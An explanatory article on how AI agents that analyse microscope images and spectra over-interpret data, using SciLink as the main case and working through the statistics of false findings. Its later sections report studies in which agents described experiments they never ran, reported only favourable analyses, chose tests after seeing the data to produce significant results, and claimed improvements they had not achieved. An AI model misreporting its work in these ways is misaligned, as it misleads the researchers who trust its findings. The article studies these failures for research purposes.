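# Over-interpretation by AI agents that analyse microscopy and spectroscopy data, and expert review as a remedy

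## How an AI agent turns a microscope image or a spectrum into a scientific claim

Materials scientists have begun to use AI agents to analyse microscope images and spectra. An analysis agent is a system built around a large language model. It chooses analysis tools, runs them on experimental data and writes up what the results mean. Its output is a set of claims, each a single checkable statement, such as "this crystal contains lines of missing sulfur atoms". Some agents also rate how new each claim is and propose the next measurement.

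The weakness that concerns developers is over-interpretation, in which the agent makes a claim stronger than the data and analysis support. It may go too far in explaining a real feature, or report a feature that is not in the sample. Developers usually name expert review as the safeguard, in which a domain scientist inspects the analysis and approves, rejects, corrects or redirects it. How the error arises depends on what the instruments record, which is less like a photograph than it looks.

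### What the instruments record

A scanning transmission electron microscope (STEM) moves a focused beam of electrons across a very thin specimen, line by line, and at each stop a detector counts the electrons that reach it. *Joint denoising and line distortion correction for raster-scanned image series* (2024) describes the image as the table of those counts. In the most popular mode, high-angle annular dark field (HAADF), heavier atoms send more electrons to the detector, so brightness rises with atomic number. The image is two-dimensional, and *Joint denoising and distortion correction of atomic scale scanning transmission electron microscopy* (2016) points out that the "atoms" in it are columns of atoms seen end-on. In a single layer of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a common test material, each sulfur dot is two sulfur atoms, one above the other, so a dot dimmer than its neighbours may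 be missing one of them.

A scanning probe microscope sweeps a sharp tip back and forth very close to a surface, rather than using a beam. In the oldest version, the scanning tunnelling microscope, a small voltage drives a current across the gap between tip and surface, and a feedback loop raises or lowers the tip to hold that current steady. The image plots the height of the tip. The current depends on the electrons available at each spot as well as on the distance, so a bump in the image may not correspond to a raised area on the surface.

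A spectrum is a curve of signal strength against energy, wavelength or a similar quantity. In electron energy-loss spectroscopy (EELS), the curve shows how much energy the beam's electrons lost on their way through the specimen, and certain losses are characteristic of certain elements. An experimenter can record a spectrum at one point or at every point of a regular grid. *Discovering Invariant Spatial Features in Electron Energy Loss Spectroscopy Images* (2022) calls such a grid of spectra a spectrum image, and the more general name is a hyperspectral map. A grid of 100 by 100 points holds 10,000 spectra, too many for a person to read one at a time.

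Analysts therefore compress the map, often by spectral unmixing. Dobigeon and Brun (2012), in *Spectral mixture analysis of EELS spectrum-images*, borrowed the technique from earth scientists, who use it on aerial and satellite images to work out how much of a pixel is water and how much is grass. The method treats every measured spectrum as a mixture of a few component spectra:

$$R(x,y,E) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i(x,y)\, r_i(E)$$

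Here $R$ is the signal measured at position $(x,y)$ and energy $E$, $r_i$ is the $i$-th component spectrum, and $A_i$ is a map of how much of that component each point contains. Many different sets of components can reproduce the same data about equally well, so the method has to add a constraint to pick one. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which microscopists use widely, forbids negative values, which is sensible because a detector's counts can't be negative. Principal component analysis allows them and, according to *Discovering Invariant Spatial Features in Electron Energy Loss Spectroscopy Images*, tends to give components with no physical meaning. Because the components depend partly on the method, identifying one as a chemical phase is an interpretation, whether a person or an AI agent does it.

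### Noise and artefacts

Noise is random variation that differs each time the experimenter repeats a measurement. Electron counts, for example, follow Poisson statistics, so their standard deviation is the square root of the average count. If a column of ten atoms sends 100 electrons to the detector on average, the standard deviation is 10, and identical columns will commonly give anything from 90 to 110 counts. An eleventh atom would add about 10 counts, so a single measurement is not enough to tell whether a column has ten atoms or eleven. With a hundred times as many electrons, the averages become 10,000 and 11,000, the standard deviation is only about 100, and the two kinds of column are easy to distinguish. *Towards atom counting from first moment STEM images* (2024) describes the same effect in HAADF images, where thicker columns have a wider spread of intensities and the groups for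 neighbouring atom counts overlap more.

An artefact is a pattern that the instrument, the sample preparation or the processing puts into the data. It is not random and can look very orderly. For example, if the tip of a tunnelling microscope ends in two points instead of one, both points pass current, and the image shows the surface plus a second, shifted copy of it. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025) simulates this fault by combining an image with a displaced version of itself, after allowing for the difference in height between the two points. In such an image, every molecule has a copy at the same distance and in the same direction, so an observer who did not know about the tip could report in good faith that the molecules come in pairs. The tip can also change during a scan. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*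 (2026) describes tips with more than one "mini-tip", on which the point where the current flows can shift partway through an image.

Noise and artefacts need different remedies. Averaging many scans reduces noise, but it only sharpens the duplicate features produced by a double tip. The experimenter has to change something about the measurement to expose an artefact. *Critical assessment of the evidence for striped nanoparticles* (2013) lists ways to do this for tunnelling images: comparing the forward and backward sweeps, scanning the same feature again, rotating the scan direction, zooming in, and deliberately altering the tip. A program that receives only one finished image file cannot perform any of these checks.

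### From a data file to a scored claim

In *EAA*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) define an agent as an autonomous system that collects information about its environment and acts on it to reach an objective. Their own agent helps to run X-ray microscopy at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and its design is fairly typical. A program sends the user's instruction to the language model. If the model's reply contains a tool request, such as one to acquire an image or move a motor, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model with the whole conversation so far (the context). This loop continues until a reply contains no tool request or includes an explicit signal to stop. An optional long-term memory carries notes from one session to the next. Because language models sometimes make things up or call the wrong tool, Du and colleagues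 also let ordinary code run the process and call the model only at particular steps.

In 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States introduced SciLink, an open-source system that applies much the same structure to interpreting data. It uses specialised machine-learning models and numerical routines for measurement and large language models for reasoning. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) divides the work similarly, using algorithms for the quantitative steps and an agent for interpretation where the task requires it.

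SciLink's pipeline begins with a data file and a description of the experiment. The researcher can write the description in ordinary language, and the software converts it into a structured record of the technique, the sample and the settings. The name of the material is therefore usually in the system before any analysis starts. A coordinating agent then picks a specialist. SciLink's *LLM-powered agents for scientific research automation*, the documentation that accompanies the software, lists four:

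| Specialist agent | What it does | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier-transform microscopy agent | finds repeating patterns and where in the image they occur | grains, phases, atomic-resolution images |
| Segmentation agent | outlines and counts particles | images of nanoparticles |
| Hyperspectral agent | unmixes maps of spectra | EELS, X-ray and Raman maps |
| Curve-fitting agent | fits peaks and other models to a single curve | X-ray diffraction, photoluminescence |

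The choice matters, since each specialist can only report the kind of thing its tools measure. The segmentation agent will return particles.

The agent then takes measurements. From an atomic-resolution image, it may produce a histogram of column brightness, the distances between neighbouring atoms and a map of local arrangements. For a single spectrum, it fits a curve and calculates how good the fit is, using a figure called R². An example in an earlier release of SciLink's documentation sets the R² threshold at 0.95, meaning that the curve must account for at least 95% of the variation in the data. A curve can meet this threshold even if some of its peaks don't correspond to anything in the material.

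A language model then writes an interpretation of these numbers and plots. At this step, "a row of dim columns" can become "a line of sulfur vacancies". The first description comes from an algorithm that another researcher could rerun, while the second depends on what the model has learned about MoS₂, the description the user supplied and the prompt. The model can be swapped for another. SciLink used Google's Gemini by default in 2025, and its developers also ran the analysis on a laboratory workstation with Gemma 3, a smaller open model. They judged the 27-billion-parameter version comparable to Gemini for their tasks, but the 12-billion-parameter version did not follow SciLink's long instructions very well.

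The system extracts claims from the interpretation, which its developers want to be falsifiable, and adds search keywords to each. It rewrites each claim as a research question and passes it to a literature agent from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents to search and summarise scientific papers. Another component, the NoveltyScorer, uses the search results to rate the claim's novelty from 1 to 5, with higher scores for claims that go further beyond the published literature.

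A sample session in SciLink's documentation, which is an illustration and not an experimental result, shows how the scale is used. The claim that two crystal phases of MoS₂ coexist in the sample gets a 2 because it is well documented. A value for the density of sulfur vacancies gets a 3 because similar measurements exist. The claim that one of the phases occurs only within 5 nanometres of grain boundaries (the seams between differently oriented crystals) gets a 4 because prior reports are limited. The developers' published demonstrations all scored 2 or 3.

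The score measures only novelty, so a real discovery could earn a 4, but so could a tip artefact that no paper had yet reported as a discovery. The developers point out that the FutureHouse agent they used for the search behind the score did not analyse figures, so it could miss a finding that a paper shows in an image but does not state in the main text. This seems a serious gap in microscopy, where so much of the evidence is in the images, and it would raise scores by making known findings look new.

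At the end of the pipeline, SciLink proposes a simulation or a further experiment. For a simulation, it builds a model of the claimed structure and prepares the input for density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's properties from its atoms. The calculation predicts how the structure would behave if it existed, but it tests the claim only when someone compares the prediction with a measurement. For further experiments, SciLink ranks the claims by novelty score. In a longer version of the sample session, from the earlier release of SciLink's documentation, the claim that scored 4 comes first, with a proposal to examine more than 20 grain boundaries and map them by EELS. The proposal is sensible, and a false claim might well fail this test. But ranking by novelty also means that instrument time goes first to the claims with the least support in earlier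 work.

### Why the system looks for surprises

SciLink's developers say they chose this design to allow for serendipity. They argue that automated laboratories have become very good at testing hypotheses chosen in advance, but risk missing unexpected findings because their builders optimise them for efficiency. As examples of accidental discoveries, they cite penicillin, radioactivity and the excess antenna noise that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson measured in the 1960s, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. They want a system that examines every observation, including those outside the original question, and checks whether any of them is new.

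The antenna story is a good argument for paying attention to oddities, but Penzias and Wilson first had to do the work of ruling out the antenna itself as the source of the noise. An unexpected feature in an image may also come from the instrument, and an agent told to find interesting features faces this problem in every dataset.

### SciLink in 2026 and its stated limitation

The system has grown a good deal since 2025. PNNL's project page now describes three coordinating agents, one each for experimental analysis, planning experimental campaigns and simulation, and each has its own specialists. The system also handles data from tissue sections and chromatography. Separate agents review results, challenge assumptions and help decide whether work should proceed, be revised or go to a human researcher. Users can choose how much the system does without them. The page gives no figures for how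 often the reviewing agents catch a wrong claim.

Maxim Ziatdinov, the PNNL scientist who leads the work, says in PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) that SciLink can plan experiments, analyse the data and use the results to refine a hypothesis or propose a new one. Use of SciLink is also spreading. According to an August 2026 news release from PNNL, the laboratory's shared platform for autonomous research, ARCADIA, uses it. The director of PNNL's robotics centre expects autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years". In the same release, PNNL promises checkpoints at which human scientists confirm that an agent's actions or conclusions are sound before work proceeds.

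Those checkpoints address a problem that SciLink's developers described in 2025. They wrote that their analysis agents can sometimes over-interpret experimental data because they are meant to identify interesting features. They called human feedback a crucial feature for mitigating this, since an expert can steer the agent's reasoning. They did not report how often the agents over-interpret or how much the feedback helps. They said a proper test requires a large amount of new, unpublished experimental data and an effort by the wider research community, and that they would publish the results as such evaluations become available.

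## What counts as over-interpretation

A claim is over-interpreted if it is stronger than the data and the analysis support, even if it turns out to be right. A false finding is a reported feature that is not there or is not what the report says it is, and even a well-supported claim can turn out to be one.

The easiest way to judge support is to set the claim against a rival explanation. If $E$ is the evidence, $C$ the claim and $C'$ the rival, the likelihood ratio is

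$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid C')}$$

or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is. When the ratio is close to 1, the evidence can't separate the two, however sharp the image looks. An agent over-interprets if its wording excludes a plausible rival that its evidence does not exclude. "This sulfur site is dim" excludes very little. "This site has lost a sulfur atom" excludes everything else that could make the site dim, so an image can be good enough for the dimness and not for the missing atom.

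A claim can also be an over-interpretation because it is too broad, even if it is negative. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that are prompted to check their own work for over-interpretation. The prompt gives the example of an agent declaring a whole class of methods ineffective after one specific run.

### Four steps from a dim spot to a discovery

Between an image and a discovery there are usually four steps, and the claim can outrun its support at any of them.

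| Step | Claim about a dim spot in MoS₂ | A rival to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | This site is dimmer than its neighbours | Random variation in the electron count |
| Identifying | A sulfur atom is missing | An oxygen atom has taken its place |
| Explaining | The crystal already lacked the atom before imaging | The electron beam knocked the atom out |
| Calling it new | Nobody has reported this defect | The search missed an earlier report |

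Detection depends on statistics and repetition. In *Hopping Transport through Defect-induced Localized States in Molybdenum Disulfide*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2013) counted defects in more than 30 areas from three samples. They filtered their electron microscope images to make the defects easier to see, and confirmed that the defects were also visible in the unfiltered images.

An image can show that a defect exists without showing what it is. Researchers had long taken the most common defects in MoS₂ and related materials to be vacancies. In *Identifying substitutional oxygen as a prolific point defect*, Barja, Refaely-Abramson and colleagues (2018) examined these defects in two of the related materials, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. The defects looked like vacancies in their scanning probe images, but simulated images of a missing selenium atom, and of an oxygen or hydrogen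 atom in its place, all fitted the measurement equally well. The likelihood ratio between vacancy and oxygen was therefore about 1, and more certainty that the defect existed would not have changed it.

Barja and colleagues used a different kind of measurement to distinguish the candidates. They held the tip over a defect and measured which energies its electrons could have. According to their calculations, a selenium vacancy should add a state inside the band gap, the range of energies that normally has no states, while an oxygen atom should not. They found no such state, and ran control experiments to check that the instrument wasn't masking one. Then they heated tungsten disulfide to about 600°C in a vacuum to create sulfur vacancies, which had a distinctive electronic signature that the original defects lacked. They concluded that the common defects were very probably oxygen atoms.

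Identifying a defect does not establish what caused it. *Two-dimensional transition metal dichalcogenides under electron irradiation* (2012) reports that an 80 keV electron beam creates sulfur vacancies in a sheet of MoS₂ as it is being imaged. Qiu and colleagues used the same beam energy, so they tracked the number of vacancies in one area of 12 by 12 nanometres. It rose from 65 to 70 in 62 seconds. From this rate they estimated that imaging had created about 10¹² of the roughly 10¹³ vacancies per square centimetre they observed, so most must have been there already.

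This is good evidence about what caused the defects, but it would look much the same if they were oxygen atoms. Qiu and colleagues identified them as sulfur vacancies by matching their brightness profile to a simulation. Barja and colleagues later warned that a vacancy and an oxygen atom differ only subtly in this type of microscope, and that an image clear enough to tell them apart needs an electron dose that creates many new defects. The 2013 experiment is better evidence of when the defects formed than of what they are.

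A claim that a finding is new needs evidence from outside the experiment, and the search for that evidence depends on identifying the finding correctly. *Operationalizing Serendipity*, by SciLink's developers (Yao, Samantray and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the search with the question of whether anyone has observed a nitrogen vacancy in monolayer tungsten disulfide. Taken literally, this means a missing nitrogen atom, but tungsten disulfide contains no nitrogen. The example is presumably a slip, but finding no earlier reports of such a defect would not be evidence of novelty.

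A successful literature search can mislead in the other direction. On PyPI, a public index of Python packages, *SciLink*'s developers describe its literature agent as a way to "validate claims and assess novelty". Earlier reports of a defect make it more plausible in a new sample of the same material, but they can't establish that a particular image shows it.

### Errors that are easy to confuse with it

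Fabrication is the most serious of the related errors and, in principle, the simplest to check for, because a fabricated result does not match the record of what the agent did. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an assessment of a system that writes machine-learning papers, lists two separate problems. In some papers, the system described extra experiments that it had never run, despite an explicit instruction not to do so. In others, it reported findings that were not evident from a real figure. Checking a log of the agent's actions would reveal the invented experiments but not the misread figures.

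Selective reporting falls between the two. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines the numbers in agent-written papers and cites two case studies in which the problem was selective reporting rather than invented results. Suppose an agent tries twenty brightness thresholds and reports only the one that produces a line of defects. Every number in its report is real, but the evidence for the line is much weaker than it appears. The "analysis" in the definition therefore has to include the attempts the agent left out.

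Over-interpretation also differs from coding errors, since an agent can write correct code and still draw a wrong conclusion. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI models raw data from a large Alzheimer's disease study and asked whether the data supported, contradicted or left undetermined each of 36 claims from published papers. In all 18 runs, the agents' code reproduced the numbers they reported and passed the checks for data-processing errors. Yet each model agreed with the expert reference answer in only 79 of 108 judgements, or 73%.

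One of these disagreements is a clear case of over-interpretation. An association in the data reappeared in only 68% of 2,000 random resamplings of the participants, so the reference answer was "undetermined". Claude Opus 5.5 called the claim supported in all three of its runs. In one run, it relied on 94% of its analysis variants giving a significant result, although all the variants used the same participants and its own resampling interval included zero. Its calculations were correct, but it counted the same evidence many times.

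Zhong and colleagues also recorded the opposite error, in which an agent fails to report a finding that the data support. Six of 36 participants with both amyloid and tau, two proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease, later developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 participants with neither. GPT-6 Astra judged the difference undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, even though its own confidence interval excluded no difference. Across the benchmark, Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. The two models were equally accurate but erred mostly in opposite directions, so an overall error rate is a poor measure of over-interpretation.

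Misclassification is harder to distinguish from over-interpretation. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, identified small dark objects in a cell as ribosomes when they were stress granules. Ribosomes tend to be smaller and more regular, with lower contrast, so the image contained enough information to identify the objects correctly. In over-interpretation, as with the oxygen atoms, the agent answers a question that the evidence does not settle. The two overlap, because a misread label is also an unsupported claim, but the remedies differ. A second look at the same image could correct the ribosome label, whereas re-examining the selenium sites would not have revealed the oxygen.

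### Hard cases for the definition

An agent can reach a correct answer from evidence that doesn't support it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data behind biology questions to test whether agents noticed. In one test, the expression values of two genes, HES1 and PTPRC, were swapped. Claude Opus 5.5 found that just 1% of the cells in question expressed HES1, but still chose that gene by elimination, "not because the data show it". HES1 was the answer in the benchmark's key, so the agent got full marks.

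By the definition above, "the data show HES1" would be an over-interpretation even if HES1 is the right gene. The agent didn't quite say that, because it disclosed how it had chosen. A system that reported the same answer without that explanation would be over-interpreting. Reasoning by elimination isn't wrong in itself, and Barja and colleagues also used it, ruling out hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and silicon before they settled on oxygen. But a microscope image, unlike a multiple-choice question, doesn't come with a complete list of possible answers, so their test on deliberately created vacancies matters a great deal.

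A correct measurement can also come with a wrong explanation. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons, using simulated flashes of light at a detector embedded in ice. Three of the five agents that received no hints computed the share of each event's light that arrived in the first 20–25% of the event's duration. At 10 metres this worked well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

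Their own simulated events contradicted the burst explanation. When "early" meant the first nanosecond, muon events had a larger share of early light than electron events, 0.37 against 0.17. Electron events contained more light, including a few very late photons that lengthened the event, so the rest of the light fell in its first quarter. By 25 metres the difference was gone, and both averages were 0.51. The separation at 10 metres was a sound finding but the burst was an over-interpretation, which is a good reason to judge the parts of a compound claim separately. Eulig found this pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two other models.

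A hedged claim can still be an over-interpretation if the hedge doesn't cover the uncertain part. A dim spot is enough to support "possibly a sulfur vacancy", which claims only that a vacancy is one plausible explanation. Eulig points out that an agent can be honest about where its method works and still make a false claim about why it works. Similarly, a microscopy agent that reports "sulfur vacancies, in the region imaged" limits its claim to that region but still presents the identification as certain.

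Hedges can also disappear later in the pipeline. A literature query about whether anyone has seen a given defect does not include how confident the agent is that the defect is there, and a simulation of the crystal either includes the atom or leaves it out.

### Two SciLink demonstrations

Yao and colleagues published examples of SciLink's output to demonstrate how the software works, and they say that they are not reporting discoveries. Two of the examples show how much interpretation can separate a measurement from a claim, though this does not imply that either claim is false.

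**Sulfur vacancies in MoS₂.** The agent received a HAADF image of a single layer of MoS₂ and a description of the sample. Neural networks located the columns of atoms, and a statistical model sorted their surroundings into types. SciLink made its usual measurements for an atomic-resolution image, and one type formed a line on the map of local arrangements. From the measurements and the map, the agent inferred a high concentration of sulfur vacancies organised into extended line defects. This claim scored 2 out of 5 for novelty because the phenomenon is known but not textbook material.

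The measurements most directly support the claim that the line exists. Identifying it as a row of vacancies would require ruling out oxygen. As a rough rule, brightness in a HAADF image rises with the square of the atomic number, which is 16 for sulfur and 8 for oxygen. A site with two sulfur atoms then has a relative brightness of 512, a site with one missing has 256, and a site with oxygen in the gap has 320. Both defective sites would look clearly dimmer than a full one, but telling them apart requires a much less noisy image. Comparing the image with simulations of both structures would show whether it is good enough, and spectroscopy at the line could test for oxygen directly. Barja and colleagues studied other compounds, so their result makes oxygen a serious candidate in MoS₂ but does not confirm it.

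Determining the line's origin requires a record of beam exposure. Qiu and colleagues found far fewer line defects than single vacancies in their samples, and reported that line defects started to appear after hundreds of seconds under the beam. A single image can't show how long the area had already been exposed, but a series of quick, low-dose images could. SciLink instead built a computer model of the defect, a step that Yao and colleagues present as a route to more quantitative validation. The model starts from missing sulfur atoms, so it could help identify the defect only if compared with a rival model containing oxygen.

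**Phase segregation in an organic film.** The second dataset mapped photoluminescence, the light a material emits after absorbing light, from a thin film of the organic semiconductor PTCDI. The instrument used a sharp tip to concentrate the light and resolve very small details. SciLink's spectral unmixing produced three components, which the agent interpreted as nanoscale phase segregation. This claim also scored 2.

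A phase is a region with its own composition or molecular arrangement, and segregation means that such regions have separated. Photoluminescence does not measure composition or molecular arrangement directly. Strain or a change in thickness can alter the emission within a single phase, and the gap between tip and film affects how bright a spot appears. Unmixing can represent any of these variations as extra components. A claim of segregation therefore needs a measurement at the same places that responds to structure or chemistry, such as diffraction or Raman spectroscopy. Repeating the scan with another tip would help rule out the tip as the cause.

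SciLink itself proposed a finer photoluminescence map, with 5-nanometre steps, to resolve the shape of the "hotspots" where one component was strong. It would be informative if the hotspots failed to reappear, but if they did, the researchers would see their outlines much more clearly without learning whether they were a separate phase.

### Whether a hypothesis should meet the standard of a finding

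A natural defence of such claims is that they are only hypotheses. In Yao and colleagues' paper, the agents generate "hypotheses" that the system then handles as "claims", and the MoS₂ vacancies appear as the agent's "key finding". Whether this output is judged by the standard for hypotheses or for claims makes a large practical difference.

There is a good case for leniency, because a hypothesis has to go beyond the evidence or there would be nothing to test. Burgess and colleagues based their benchmark on how biologists work. They treat understanding an image, proposing an explanation and designing an experiment as separate tasks, and they describe the second as choosing among many possible explanations with incomplete information. An agent that had to exclude oxygen before it could mention vacancies would never suggest the experiment that excludes oxygen. It would also make more of Astra's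 kind of error, and too many of those would defeat the purpose of a system built to catch unexpected discoveries.

The reason to be strict is that an agent may build further work on its own unsupported hypotheses. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. On one task, a competition to train a model faster, the agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of their modifications did. They then built on these verdicts, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended an improvement that wasn't real. The agents were optimising software, so the figure doesn't carry over to microscopy, but agents analysing microscopy data could also mistake noise for a finding and build on it.

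The volume of claims that agents can produce makes over-interpretation worse. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than science can verify them. A coding agent can run its program to see whether it works, but an agent that only analyses data can try one method after another without ever running an experiment that could prove its claims wrong. It therefore accumulates hypotheses that only appear to have support.

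The leniency seems right only for the explanation, not for the observation it explains. "These dim sites may be vacancies" is a useful hypothesis only if the sites really are dim, so the evidence for dimness should meet the full standard even when the evidence for vacancies does not. An agent can fairly go further than its evidence if it marks where it does so and names the main rival explanation, so that the next experiment can test between the two.

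How strictly to judge an output also depends on who acts on it. SciLink now has three levels of autonomy, according to PNNL. In "co-pilot" mode, a researcher reviews and approves the agent's actions and can treat a hypothesis as a suggestion. In "autonomous" mode, the agents decide what to accept within defined workflows. If a hypothesis directs the next measurement without anyone reading it, it is being used as a finding, even if it is labelled a hypothesis.

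## Why searching for interesting features produces false findings

An analysis agent that examines many features, few of which are real, can fill a report with false findings even if every test it runs is sound. Filtering the results for novelty can increase the proportion of false findings, and so can choosing the analysis after looking at the data.

### When few of the candidates are real

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an agent examines 200 candidate features in a set of images, such as dim spots, odd spacings and unexpected peaks. Ten are real and 190 are noise. The agent's test flags 80% of the real features (a power of 0.8) and 5% of the noise (a false-alarm rate of 0.05). On average it flags 8 real features and 9.5 false ones, so 54% of its findings are false.

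It is easy to mistake a 5% false-alarm rate for a 5% chance that a flagged feature is false. The second figure also depends on how many of the candidates were real to begin with:

$$\frac{10}{190} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = \frac{8}{9.5}$$

The first fraction is the odds that a candidate is real before the test, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is 16. A ratio of 16 is respectable evidence, but the odds against each candidate were 19 to 1 before the test. If 100 of the 200 features had been real, the same test would have flagged 80 real ones and 5 false ones, so only 6% of the findings would have been false. An agent that is reliable when asked about one expected peak can therefore be unreliable when asked to find anything interesting.

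A stricter threshold reduces false findings but misses more real features. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.001 and the power to 0.5, the agent would flag 5 real features and about 0.2 false ones, but it would miss half of the real features. Statisticians manage this trade-off with false-discovery-rate procedures, which require the number of features tested. That number is hard to determine for a language model, because a model that comments on the three features that stand out in a plot has in effect considered and rejected all the others, and no log records them.

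### What a novelty filter does to the findings

Now suppose the system drops every flagged feature that matches an earlier report, and that 80% of the real features and 30% of the noise match one. Real features match more often because they tend to recur from sample to sample, so other researchers have probably reported most of them. Noise matches only when it happens to resemble something known.

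| Stage | Real | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 190 | 95% |
| Flagged by the test | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| Left after the novelty filter | 1.6 | 6.65 | 81% |

With these numbers, the filter raises the proportion of false features, because a false feature has a 70% chance of surviving it and a real one has a 20% chance. The absence of a match is therefore evidence against a feature, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.29.

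The filter would help if false features matched the literature more often than real ones. With the two percentages swapped, 5.6 real features and 1.9 false ones would remain, and the false share would fall to 25%. This could happen if most of the agent's mistakes are false reports of well-documented features. For example, a language model trained on many papers about sulfur vacancies in MoS₂ may misidentify noise as vacancies, and the filter would remove these false claims because they match many papers. A filter could also search for papers about artefacts and drop features that resemble known ones. If real and false features matched equally often, the filter would shorten the list without changing the false share.

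It is unclear which case applies to SciLink. It ranks claims by novelty and keeps the familiar ones, but a researcher who has time to follow up only the top few gets much the same result as if the familiar ones had been dropped.

Everything above also assumes that the novelty rating is accurate. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. Three AI judges then rated hypotheses on the same scales, and their ratings did not correlate with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. Automated measures of novelty did little better than chance at picking the more novel of two hypotheses. Bao and colleagues did not test SciLink's scorer, which has the advantage of starting from a literature search. The one AI judge that could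 search the literature came closest to the scientists' ratings. If novelty scores were random, selecting findings by them would not change the share that are false, but it would not help to find anything new either.

### Many looks at the same data

If an agent looks for a feature once, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, noise has one chance to fool it. If it looks 20 times and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

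$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An agent can easily take twenty looks at an image, since it can change the crop, the filter, the brightness threshold or the number of spectral components and get a new result within minutes. These looks are not independent because they all use the same image, so the true chance of at least one false finding will be somewhere between 5% and 64%. It is closer to 5% if the variations hardly change the result.

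If the agent in the 200-candidate example tested each candidate three times independently and reported a feature whenever any test was positive, its false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 14%. It would flag about 27 false features. Even if the extra tests helped it catch all ten real ones, 73% of its findings would be false.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

An agent that runs only one test can have the same risk of a false finding as one that runs twenty, if it looks at the data first and picks the test they suggest. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) illustrates this with an agent studying a rise in the minimum wage. The agent could test for an effect on teenagers' employment or on adults'. It sees a larger change among teenagers, so it tests teenagers and reports the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong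 if there is no effect.

Either test would have been valid if the researcher had chosen it in advance. But the agent would have tested adults if the random variation had gone the other way, and the p-value does not account for that. This can happen even when the agent is not hunting for a good result.

The equivalent in microscopy would be an agent that notices a dim row of atoms, draws a box around it and tests whether the box is dimmer than the rest of the image. Every noisy image has a dimmest row, and that is the row the agent will notice. In an image with 50 independent rows and no defects, there is a 92% chance that at least one row will test as significantly dimmer at the 5% level.

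Gunsilius and colleagues measured the effect by giving four AI agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asking for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test at the usual threshold would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time, and the agent with the highest rate did so 98% of the time. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to run after seeing the data.

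An agent's account of its own restraint is also a poor guide. Analysing real data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search. But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on subsamples of the data, it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis if that analysis gave a significant result. The problem is not universal, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout in the team's other application, which used a well-known minimum-wage dataset.

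An agent can also bias its conclusion without changing its calculations. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two agents that were told to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. This instruction barely changed their estimates. For one agent, the share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which was within the margin of error, but the agent's verdict reversed. The other agent more often counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant, doing so in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 under the ordinary instructions. A reviewer who reran the code would get the same numbers and could easily miss both changes.

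### Phantom evidence

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) combines these problems in a single likelihood ratio, which is how often an output looks convincing when the claimed target is present, divided by how often it looks convincing when the target is absent. A capable system nearly always produces something convincing when the target is present, so the numerator is already close to 1. The value of the evidence then depends on how often the system produces a convincing output when the target is absent.

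Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that people badly misjudge how likely a convincing output is to appear by luck. Someone who sees a detailed output may imagine perhaps a million alternatives and conclude that the chance of a lucky match is one in a million. But a generative model's outputs cluster in a small part of that range, where many outputs are convincing. If a convincing output appears one time in 50 when the target is absent, the system has only 50 "effective options", however many outputs are possible. A microscopy agent could word a report on MoS₂ in millions of ways, but a large share of those reports would probably mention vacancies, grain boundaries or a second phase.

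Their illustrative values are a million imagined options, 50 effective ones, a power of 0.9 and a choice among 20 analyses:

| Situation | Chance of a convincing output with no target | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer imagines | 0.000001 | 900,000 |
| 50 effective options, one analysis | 0.02 | 45 |
| 50 effective options, best of 20 analyses | 0.33 | 2.7 |

The 0.33 in the last row comes from the repeated-looks formula, $1 - (1 - 1/50)^{20}$. Phantom evidence is the gap between the ratio the observer imagines and the real one, which Kamitani and Shirakawa measure on a logarithmic scale. In the last row, the observer overestimates the evidence by a factor of about 330,000. The calculation slightly understates the agent's evidence, because it keeps the power at 0.9 even though 20 analyses would give a real target more chances to show up. Even with perfect power, the real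 ratio would be only 3.

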